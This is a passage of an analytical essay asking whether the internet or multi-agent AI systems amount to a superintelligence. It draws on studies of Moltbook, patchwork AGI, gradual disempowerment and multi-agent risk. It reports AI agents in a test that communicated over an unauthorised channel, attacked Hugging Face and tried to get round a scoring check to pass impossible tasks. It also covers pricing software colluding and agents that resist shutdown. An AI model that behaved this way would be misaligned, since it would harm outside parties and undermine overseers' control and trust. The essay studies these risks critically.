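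Her claim is about control, however, and a single company can sometimes interrupt a system it doesn't control. The company that ran the Chicago exchange didn't own the trading programs or understand all of them, yet it could pause their E-Mini trading because those trades had to pass through its system. A hybrid megasystem would be harder to stop if its parts could communicate through many channels and no one had prepared a way to pause it. It might still have to rent computers, use DNS and pay bills, and each of these would give someone a way to interrupt it. Several parties can therefore stop parts of the network at high cost, so humans have some control over it, but it isn't "leashed in", her term for a system that one organisation controls.

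### Natural selection online

The second half of the premise is that the internet evolves by itself. If this means only that it changes without a central plan, it is true, as it is of languages and cities. The more interesting claim is that the internet undergoes natural selection, because selection can produce abilities and drives that nobody put there. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions:

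- **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
- **Inheritance:** offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members.
- **Differential reproduction:** some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ.

None of these conditions requires genes, and online content sometimes meets them. Suppose two versions of a joke are circulating, and the funnier one makes up 1% of the copies. Each copy of the funnier version leads to 1.2 copies the next day, and each copy of the other leads to one. After 30 days, the funnier version has about 237 times as many copies as it started with and makes up about 71% of the total. Nobody chose this result, although people chose which copies to share. However, inheritance is unreliable because people rewrite and combine jokes. A platform can also change which version spreads by altering its ranking.

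Inheritance is more reliable in software, since a copy of a program is normally exact. Programmers copy open-source code, change it and publish new versions, and others copy the versions that work best. But programmers can plan several steps ahead and borrow from any program they like, whereas an animal can't take a useful organ from another species. The process is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. Selection still operates when breeders choose the parents, but the breeders' aims explain much of the result.

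Firms vary, and some grow while others close. Their methods spread when employees leave to start new companies or when rivals copy them. But a successful firm often expands instead of producing new firms, and it can replace its whole way of working without closing. Economists can still speak of selection among firms in the looser sense that only some survive.

The internet as a whole fails the test much more clearly. There is only one internet, and it has no offspring to inherit its features. If a change helps it last, it has no rival internets to displace. Selection among jokes or programs can still change what the network contains, just as selection among plants changes a forest even though the forest itself has no descendants.

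Schneider also denies that a global brain's evolution would be Darwinian. She attributes it to market forces, the speed and cost of computing, regulation and other factors, and says no theory of evolution yet exists for this form of intelligence. Such an intelligence might never reach milestones from human history, such as consciousness, and might reach others that no animal has. Her conclusion is right for the network as a whole, but her list of causes doesn't establish it. Markets and regulations could be part of the environment that selects among programs or firms, as climate and predators are for animals.

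The difference affects what people should expect the internet to do when someone tries to turn it off. As Kevin Kelly argued on The Technium, a net with no need to reproduce may have no instinct to survive. But a computer worm on the internet that copies itself and hides from security software will outlast one that is easy to find, even if its author never thought about survival. When the internet as a whole comes back after a shutdown, it is because the people who need it reconnect it.

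## Whether AI agents on the internet change the answer

The last premise is that the system is artificial. Kelly rejected it because the intelligence of his One Machine came from billions of people, and most of the network's successes support his view. People supplied the word associations in the Brussels experiments, the ideas in Kasparov's chess game and the sightings of red balloons. But programs now write, search, buy and reply online without a person operating them, so part of the network might keep solving problems even if its users stopped.

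### What would be left without people

If everyone stopped using the internet tomorrow but the machines had power, whatever the network could still do would be its artificial part.

This test should remove only what people do from now on. Every large language model learned from human writing, but so did every historian, and we still credit historians with their own conclusions.

| Part of the network | What it could still do | What it would lose |
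|---|---|---|
| Packet network | Forward packets and avoid broken links | Repairs, and most of its traffic |
| Wikipedia | Show its existing articles | Nearly all new articles and corrections |
| A forum for programmers | Show old answers | Most answers to new questions |
| A company's language model | Answer whatever it could answer before | Anyone to ask questions or notice mistakes |
| Agent population | Carry on with standing instructions | New instructions, and anyone who wants the results |

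Without people contributing, the forum and Wikipedia would lose most of their ability to deal with anything new, while the language model would lose almost none. The human-machine network therefore becomes more artificial whenever a programmer asks a chatbot instead of a forum about an error message, even though the cables and routers stay the same.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, discuss a stricter version of this test in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). That version would define superintelligence as a system that performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They decide against it, partly because it sets a very high bar and partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards results they found worthwhile. It is still a good way to think about whether a system's intelligence is artificial.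 If a network scored 100 on some broad set of tasks with its users and 95 without them, it would be reasonable to call its intelligence artificial, but not if it scored 20 without them. Nobody has done this experiment on the internet, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

### How much of the traffic is automated

The share of web traffic that comes from programs is much easier to measure. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts it at more than 53% in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Imperva, a security company owned by the French group Thales, sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

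A bot is a program that visits websites or uses online services automatically. The engineering institution IET explains that the report divides bots into good ones, which do legitimate or useful work, and bad ones, which do malicious, abusive or deceptive work. A program that collects pages for a search engine would be a good bot, and one that tries out stolen passwords would be a bad bot. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* adds that the report now treats AI agents as a third category. If bad bots make up 40% of all traffic, good bots and AI agents together make up only about 13%.

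These traffic figures are a poor measure of how much of the thinking is done by machines. A network could have 90% automated traffic and still get all its good ideas from people. For example, if a program checks the price of a flight once a minute and a person opens 50 pages in a day while deciding where to go on holiday, the program's 1,440 visits make up about 97% of the traffic, but it only compares two numbers each time. Traffic figures can also understate what machines do, because a person who types one question into a chatbot may set off a long chain of machine reasoning that hardly appears in them.

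### Agents that trade skills

A more serious argument for an artificial mind online is that AI agents could be generally intelligent as a group. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an AI system that can perform any task that humans routinely can. They argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. An agent that couldn't do part of a job would pass it to one that could.

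Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth, which can run code, works out the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a summary. Together, the agents can do a financial analysis that none of them can do alone.

The example depends on how the tools are divided among the agents. If the fourth agent could also search and read filings, it could write the whole report alone. A patchwork is therefore useful only while specialists are better or cheaper than a generalist. Tomašev and colleagues expect that to last because the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates a market for specialised agents, and shared protocols that let agents find and use one another's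 skills make trading easier.

The limits of individual models are now a weaker reason for agents to work together. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could manage only software tasks that would take less than three hours. By May 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had estimated the figure for one model at 16 hours or more, based on a 50% success rate. An agent that can finish longer tasks needs less help from other agents, though it might also be better at managing them.

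Tomašev and colleagues recognise that including people could make their hypothesis trivial, since a group with enough capable humans can already do whatever humans can. They propose that the system still counts as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and only pay people for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. For instance, agents might decide to inspect a bridge and hire a climber to photograph the bolts. If an engineer decided on the inspection and asked the agents to write it up, the system would fail this test, even with the same people and programs involved.

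This is a better test of artificiality than counting people or visits, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of their account. They describe a mature economy of agents in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". If people do the orchestrating, the agents aren't solely responsible for objectives and coordination, so this economy wouldn't be a patchwork AGI even in the weaker sense.

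They also suggest how to recognise a patchwork AGI, which might have no clear moment of arrival. One sign would be a network of agents that routinely solved tasks none of its members could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Another would be stable, closely connected groups of agents forming within the network. They say their proposals concern a future network rather than the present one.

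### From many agents to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard for superintelligence. They informally describe a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The system should do this on virtually all tasks, and in perhaps a tenth of the time.

They describe four routes to such a system. Developers might build larger models, discover new methods or use AI to improve AI. The fourth route is a collective of AGI agents, each roughly as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks. The agents might form something like an automated company, or they might trade in a market that nobody designed as a single system. This route starts from agents with human-level general intelligence, so it isn't a claim about the agents now online.

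Programs might organise themselves better than people because they can communicate much faster. A chief executive with 10,000 employees would need 833 hours a week to talk to each of them for five minutes, and a week has only 168. Companies therefore have layers of managers, who summarise what they hear and lose some of it. An AI chief executive could in principle deal with every employee directly.

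There could also be very many agents. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips improve by a factor of about 1.5, spending on them grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. There could then be more copies of a model than there are people for each copy that runs today. They stress that the trend may not last and that much of the extra power may go into larger models rather than more copies.

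More copies would not necessarily mean more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think that human organisations gain from working in parallel and from combining people with different specialities. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but how much they can gain from specialising is an open question when they differ only in their instructions and what they have read. In today's groups of agents, the gains often come from parallel work, and the specialisation is often superficial. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, and a large group with highly correlated errors is only about as accurate as a few independent judges.

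### A growing city, and a wall of stupidity

James Evans and two colleagues on a Google research team expect a great increase in collective intelligence rather than a single mind. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy. In their view, the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

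Evans and his co-authors find the same pattern inside AI models. Some models work through a problem in writing before they answer it, and this writing often resembles an argument between several people, in which one imagined voice proposes something, another questions it and a third checks it. When the researchers strengthened this tendency, the models became more accurate on hard problems. This is good evidence that arguing helps with reasoning. But the argument takes place inside one program, so it is weak evidence about whether programs with different owners would reason well together.

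Evans and colleagues expect the network to grow like a city, with eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents in groups that form and dissolve many times a day. People would stay involved. One person might direct many agents, for example, or one agent might serve many people. If this is right, the network could become vastly more capable, but two of the premises would still be false because it would be neither one system nor wholly artificial.

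Petter Holme, who studies networks, replied to the team's essay in *Science* with a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He objects that groups can make their members stupider as well as smarter, and suggests that the two effects might now roughly cancel out. If so, a surplus of collective intelligence would have brought humanity to its present knowledge, which people have fed into AI, but neither people nor agents would get much further.

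Holme offers this as a story that fits the facts about as well as the optimistic one, and says nobody yet knows which is right. His evidence is thin, because the diminishing returns he cites in academic science may only mean that the easy discoveries came first, as the graphene example suggested. He is more convincing when he says people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, because companies may make agents less and less like people. He also distrusts promises of a coming breakthrough from people who stand to gain from it. That is a reason to check the Google team's claims, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

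Experiments and incidents can settle more than analogies can. When many agents interact, they might form a joint mind, with abilities that arise from the interaction and that no single agent has. They might instead be copies of one model that coordinate only because they are identical, like alarm clocks set to the same time. Or their activity might be noise that only looks like social life.

### Conventions among language models

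The cleanest evidence comes from a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; journal version 2025), in which Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues put language models into groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from the same list. If the names matched, both earned a reward. Otherwise, both lost points and saw what the other had chosen. The agents remembered only a few of their own recent rounds, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group.

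The groups settled on a shared name anyway, without a leader or a vote. They often favoured particular names even when agents on their own had no preference. A small group of agents that always used a different name could make the rest switch to it.

Testing agents one at a time can miss a bias that appears only when they interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 agents choose between A and B, and each is equally likely to start with either, so 50 choose A and 50 choose B. In a typical round, about 25 of the 50 pairs disagree. After a disagreement, the agent that chose B switches to A 60% of the time, and the agent that chose A switches to B 40% of the time. On average, 15 agents move to A and 10 move to B, so A now has 55 supporters. The advantage grows in later rounds, although a researcher who asked each agent for its first choice would have found no preference.

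This is a real group effect and a good example of weak emergence. The groups reached agreement too reliably for it to be noise. But it is best described as coordination among copies, which is a long way from a joint mind. Agreeing on a name is like agreeing to drive on the left, which benefits everyone but doesn't require collective intelligence. The agents in the main experiments were also copies of the same model, so they were especially likely to react to a disagreement in the same way.

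### Moltbook

Moltbook seemed at first to be a much larger example. It opened in January 2026 as a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. An owner connects an agent to the site, and at regular intervals the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It might read the latest posts, comment on one and write another. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion, debated their own consciousness and declared humanity obsolete.

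Moltbook had far fewer people than agents, but humans were far more involved than the site's description suggested. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, which found the site's database open to anyone, reports that 17,000 people were behind the agents. The site had 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 per person. It also had no way to check whether an agent was an AI or "just a human with a script", as Gal Nagli of Wiz put it in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

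De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that 184,909 agents, about 12% of those registered, had posted or commented by 6 October 2026. Nearly 124,000 were active in the busiest week, soon after the launch, and the number active each week later fell by more than 90%.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to identify which agents were acting without human prompting. An agent following its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person will post at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same 4-hour average, give about 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

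Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six of the episodes that made Moltbook famous, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that posted irregularly, one followed prompts built into the site, and one was mixed.

The timing test is not conclusive, because an agent might post irregularly when its owner's laptop is asleep. Li looked for other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, and found that they had no significant connection with timing. The test does get some support from a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand, after which the irregular posters came back first. This is consistent with people watching those agents closely, but it doesn't show that people wrote any particular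 post. Even an agent that posts on a perfectly regular schedule gets its instructions from an owner and its checklist from the site.

Conversations on Moltbook were shallow. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 93.5% of comments in the first three and a half days got no reply and that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of popular templates. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3% of interactions went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

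Some researchers found more social behavior than this. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reported that the agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced their communities' norms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that feedback hardly changed what agents wrote and that talking to each other did not make them more alike.

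Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to study how the agents responded when the site changed them. New limits on posting changed the agents' behaviour immediately, but advice to vote for good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. So when thousands of agents start doing the same thing, they may have all downloaded the same file rather than learned it from one another.

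De Marzo and colleagues found that Moltbook shares many statistical patterns with human forums. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most attract almost none, and interest in a post fades at a similar rate. These patterns show how attention is spread, but they don't show whether anyone has learned or worked out anything, since a forum could reproduce all of them with comments that made no sense.

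In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested directly for collective intelligence on Moltbook. They used their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, to post tasks with known answers. The hardest tasks were reasoning problems, meant to test whether a discussion could beat the best individual. Others required agents to combine facts from several contributors. The easiest only required each agent to add the next number to a count.

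The site did worse than individual leading models on the reasoning problems and often failed even at counting. Most of the posts about combining facts got no reply. When agents did reply, they often combined the facts correctly, so the main problem was that they rarely took part.

Moltbook is therefore mostly noise, produced by language models, their owners and the site's checklist. Without the people, the site would still have posts, but hardly any would get replies. This shows that having a very large number of agents and letting them communicate freely is not enough to make them think together, though it is often treated as sufficient. Agents might still be able to do so if they had a shared task and more reason to cooperate, which nobody had given them on Moltbook.

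### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that did have a shared purpose behaved very differently. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of them from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, later investigated what happened. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 of the agents began to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within five days they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

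Mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and those agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. According to the investigators, the attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents soon organised themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy, in which the agent that had started the board handed its work to a successor. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this successor sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to the successor. The agents also agreed on words for claiming a job, pausing it or objecting to it. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would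 help the others.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, which the members of Moltbook failed to do. The group also comes closer to being a group agent than anything on Moltbook, since its members kept shared records of their findings, had a common aim and divided the work.

It also passes most of the test of removing people. People built the models, wrote the test and started the agents, but the agents planned and divided the work. They also acquired goals that no person had given them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes.

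The agents are still better described as coordinating copies of a few models than as a new kind of mind. They came from several models, but OpenAI says that one unreleased research model drove the activity. Most of them had the same problem and similar abilities, so they could agree on a plan quickly. Their main advantage was that hundreds of agents could try different things at once and share the results, the kind of gain from parallel work that Genewein and colleagues describe.

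The incident also supports Holme. The agents believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent much of the five days trying to get around this check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put the check in place. More than a thousand agents could read one another's work, yet they still organised around a false belief. An outsider with different information might have corrected it, but another copy of the same model was more likely to share it.

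The evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the records. OpenAI removed some details from the published report. Nobody compared the group with the same number of agents working separately, so it is unclear how much cooperating helped.

The group was therefore far more artificial than the human-machine network is, but it was superhuman, if at all, in one narrow field for less than a week. One company owned all its members, and many of them stopped when their runs ended. Such a group would have to solve problems in fields as different as medicine, law and engineering to become the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe. It would also need members from many owners to be a property of the internet rather than of one laboratory. Moltbook's agents had many owners, but they could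 not reliably count together.

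## What the label does to thinking about catastrophic risk

The word "superintelligence" carries a warning about how a dangerous machine would behave. Few people would object to applying it to the internet if it only meant "very capable". In the standard picture of such a machine, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro did much to develop, a capable agent has reasons to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its final goal. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off. If people would stop it once they learned its plans, it also has a reason to hide them. Schneider likewise expects that an AI pursuing goals could develop subgoals of preserving itself and acquiring resources. If the internet is a superintelligence in this sense, it should behave the same way.

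### Does the network behave like a dangerous agent?

The table compares four predictions of the standard picture with what happens on the human-machine network.

| Prediction | What happens on the network | A simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It hides its aims | Some companies conceal research or lobbying | Each company protects its own interests, and employees, rivals and journalists expose some of what it hides |
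| It resists being stopped | People get round government shutdowns | Users want the service back |
| It gathers resources | Companies build more data centres and cables | They expect customers to pay for them |
| It plans against opponents | Some companies campaign against regulation | They expect to lose money, and their opponents campaign on the same network |

Resistance to shutdown is difficult to judge, because a network that billions of people depend on is hard to stop even if it does not resist. Timing helps to distinguish resistance from dependence. An agent that expected someone to switch it off would act beforehand, for example by copying itself elsewhere or disabling the switch. Dependence has most of its effect afterwards, when people who have lost a service complain, look for a way round the block and press the government to restore it. Internet shutdowns mostly fit the second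 pattern. Some companies and users prepare for them, but to protect their own business or access.

The internet's growth looks like an agent gathering resources, but only until demand falls. An agent that wanted more capacity would at least have used the fibre it had, but when the dot-com boom ended in 2000, investors withdrew, several telecommunications companies went bankrupt and a lot of new optical fibre lay unused for years.

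The standard picture fits some groups of AI agents better. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for instance, tried to get around a check on their work. That is a good reason to worry about agents with a shared task, but it is little evidence about the network they used.

The network itself is therefore unlikely to deceive or outmanoeuvre people. It could still be involved in a catastrophe, because a catastrophe can happen without any agent intending it.

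### Catastrophe without a single agent

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some critical event triggers a disaster. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had imagined one form of this in 2016, in *Ascended Economy?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with an ordinary company that makes batteries for electric cars. Everyone involved has some purpose outside the business, such as feeding a family, saving for retirement or driving a child to sports practice. The company then changes in four steps:

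1. It replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with robots and programs, because each replacement increases profits.
2. An investment fund run by an algorithm takes over from the human shareholders.
3. The company stops supplying family cars and makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies.
4. The same thing happens throughout the economy.

Such an economy could keep growing, and might even mine other planets, without doing anything for anybody.

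Alexander raises the main objection himself. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones had to sell to people or to companies that did. The chain of owners also ends with people. Someone would have to pay for a loop of companies that served only one another, and nobody has a reason to.

He allows that a loop might form by accident, for instance if one company turned steel into mining robots and another used the robots to mine more steel. A long supply chain might also drift away from what people want. If each of a hundred layers of suppliers served 99% of the purposes of the layer before it, the last would serve only about 37% of the original purposes.

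His real example is a book about fly genetics that two sellers' programs priced at more than $20 million. One program kept its price slightly below the other's, and the other kept its price about 27% above the first's, so each round raised both prices by roughly 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds. But this loop only changed prices, which required no materials and no buyer. A self-sustaining economy would need materials at every stage, so people would have many more chances to notice and interrupt it.

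In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested how a loop he called a "production web" could form without anyone funding it or wanting it. In his scenario, companies automate their management because programs decide faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. A supplier whose managers need a day to approve an order loses business to one that answers in a second. Eventually the automated companies can supply one another with everything they need, so they have no commercial reason to look after people, and they use up or pollute things that people need to survive. Critch calls the process "agent-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on which companies take part, because another company replaces any that withdraws.

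*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 version by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people can't agree on when or how much to slow down. It also quotes Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to general AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The figure is a personal judgement, and no data on past cases could support such a precise number.

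The usual objection is that the owners of these companies don't want to die. A program that faithfully served them would warn them of the danger and help them negotiate with other owners. The production web could then arise only with misaligned AI after all, and aligning each company's program would prevent it. This is a strong objection, but a warning is not enough if any owner who stops alone loses business to the rest. For Critch's account to hold, then, people must either notice the danger too late or fail to reach an agreement that nearly all of them badly need.

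Governments exist partly to solve problems of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain why they might fail to. Their argument does not require AI systems to seek power or to conspire:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because they can't function without human work.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute in almost every role. Companies and states that keep relying on people fall behind.
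3. People lose influence as they become less necessary. A strike has little force if the employer can do without the strikers.
4. The loss spreads. Companies use their profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people.
5. People end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and may struggle to meet even basic needs.

The authors point out that about 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Their best evidence for the effect on states comes from countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

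Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose people earn $60 of every $100 in an economy. AI then makes the economy a hundred times as large, while people's total income doubles. They are twice as rich, but they have lost power in relative terms because their share has fallen from 60% to 1.2%. If automated companies then bid up the price of land tenfold, people also lose in absolute terms, at least where land is concerned, because they can afford only a fifth as much of it as before.

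Solving the problem in one area can make it worse in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks it leaves out people's usual opposition to technologies that threaten them, and treats technology as if it developed by its own logic. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

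This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that companies will use their wealth to weaken it and that automated policing could stop protests before they grow. The dispute is largely about timing, because workers are in a far better position if they strike when AI can do a tenth of their jobs than when it can do all of them.

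The three accounts describe where competition could lead if AI can eventually do nearly everything people do. None of them requires the internet to be a superintelligence now.

### The megasystem control problem

The problem Schneider worries about could arise sooner, because it does not depend on AI replacing human work. The classic control problem concerns a single system that is more intelligent than the people responsible for it. In what she and Kyle Kilian call the megasystem control problem, rival companies' AI services interact in ways that none of the companies designed, while some users try to subvert the services. Schneider compares studying each product separately to explaining the movement of a flock by watching one bird.

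The comparison is apt, but Schneider's evidence that dangerous behaviour will emerge is weak. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents playing hide-and-seek stockpiled objects to gain an advantage. The agents were rewarded for playing well, so they had found an unexpected way to reach a goal that people had given them, but Schneider is worried about competing systems that combine into a new one with its own goals.

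*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is more specific about what could go wrong. It classifies failures by the agents' objectives and by whether the agents should cooperate.

| Failure | What the agents want | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same outcome | They fail to cooperate |
| Conflict | Different outcomes, though all could gain from a deal | They fail to cooperate |
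| Collusion | Usually different outcomes | They cooperate where they ought to compete |

Their example of miscoordination is a driving simulation. They trained one language model to move right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2. Each trained model was doing what drivers in its own country would want, so aligning it more closely with them would not have helped.

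For conflict, they describe a test in which language models shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the best models prevented collapse only 54% of the time. Taking slightly too much can cause a collapse. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's fishing doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five boats can each take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each takes 12, the lake holds 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, when the boats try to take 60 and nothing is left.

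Evidence from Germany's petrol stations suggests that collusion has already cost people money. Many stations began using adaptive pricing software around 2017. Economists found that where two stations competed, the software raised their margins by 28%, but only if both had adopted it. This makes it unlikely that the software was simply better at judging demand, although it doesn't prove that the companies intended to collude.

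These differences matter because they can require opposite remedies. The two driving models needed a channel for coordinating which side each would take, but a private channel between two pricing programs could make collusion easier. Someone who knows only that a "megasystem" is misbehaving can't tell whether to connect its parts or separate them.

Schneider's problem is broader in one respect, because an investigator can't use the three categories without knowing roughly who the agents are and what they want, which may be impossible if some members of a megasystem are hidden. Her idea is closest to what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency, in which a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no obviously risky case among advanced AI agents. The Hugging Face incident, 17 months later, is a plausible example, but those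 agents all belonged to one company, which could have tested them together.

### The case for the label

In 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared the AI that technology executives feared with the companies they ran. Elon Musk had given the example of a strawberry-picking machine that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that corporations also pursue one goal regardless of the harm when nothing restrains them. The imaginary machine lacks what he called insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its goal is good. The people who run companies have this ability, but markets seldom reward them for using it.

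Calling companies "misaligned" has some basis in law. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Leggett, who describes corporations as machines that enforce "a singleness of purpose". Leggett argues that where regulation is weak, the law can oblige a company to harm people if its shareholders would benefit. In the United States, corporations also have a right to political speech, so they can help shape the rules meant to restrain them.

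If people call such systems superintelligent, they may take existing harms more seriously. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes, and people watching for a machine to escape from a laboratory would not have noticed this. The label also draws attention to systems that no single company can align, and Schneider thinks safety work is weakest there.

Jedlička gives a more general reason to think descriptions matter. People act on their interpretation of a situation, and their actions can make the interpretation come true. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who see online harms as a failure of control might demand better controls. But if voters and officials believe nobody can control the internet, they might not try, which could make the belief come true.

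### The case against it

If corporations and the internet are superintelligences, then humanity has lived with superintelligence for centuries and survived. That record is poor evidence that we would survive an AI system that could work without people. Every corporation so far has needed people to do its work, and those people can refuse orders, resign or talk to a journalist. Even a totalitarian state needs human police. The record isn't especially comforting either, since trading companies helped to run the Atlantic slave trade.

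Suppose a harmful plan requires 200 employees to keep quiet, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it that year is only about 13%. A single program that could carry out the same plan would have no employees to expose it.

A unified system could also act much faster than an organisation and wouldn't have to settle arguments between departments. Yudkowsky's doubts about corporations' abilities at tasks such as playing Go also apply here. Regulators who know how to restrain a slow company, which people can often outthink, may have learned little about restraining a system without those weaknesses.

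The label also makes it easier to avoid blame. The CrowdStrike outage had a known cause and a company responsible for it, but blaming the internet would have identified nobody. A company whose platform promotes harmful videos would probably prefer people to talk about an emergent intelligence than about the managers who chose the platform's ranking targets.

Chiang's argument survives these objections because it doesn't depend on the label. He could say that corporations resemble the feared machine in pursuing a narrow target without claiming that they match its abilities. The other arguments for the label don't depend on it either. People can campaign against a platform's targets, or test how rival AI services interact, without deciding whether the platform or the services are superintelligent.

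### How the choice affects remedies

Someone who sees the danger as one superintelligent agent usually wants to test it before release and to align it, which means training it to act as the people responsible for it intend. Nobody trains the internet, so this remedy doesn't directly apply to the network as a whole. Laws and technical limits on how its parts interact are more promising, though each has gaps.

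Competition law usually prohibits companies from agreeing on prices, but two pricing programs may each learn that cutting prices starts a price war, and keep prices high without exchanging a message. Hammond and colleagues warn that existing laws may not cover this kind of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes Idowu and colleagues' survey of methods people already use against collusion, including penalties, audits and leniency for those who confess. These methods are hard to apply to AI agents when investigators can't tell which agent caused the harm, or when an agent can return under a new identity.

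More competition could also make Critch's problem worse, because competition pushes the companies in his scenario to automate. If they all agreed to keep human approval for large deals, they might slow the production web, but they would risk breaking the law against cartels. A government could avoid this conflict by requiring human approval by law.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Under a rule called joint and several liability, a person who suffers $900,000 of damage from three companies' agents could recover all of it from any one company, which would then have to seek contributions from the other two. The victim wouldn't have to work out how much each agent had contributed. But a court often must first find that someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developers nor the users could reasonably have expected the agents to behave as they did, the court may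 find no one liable.

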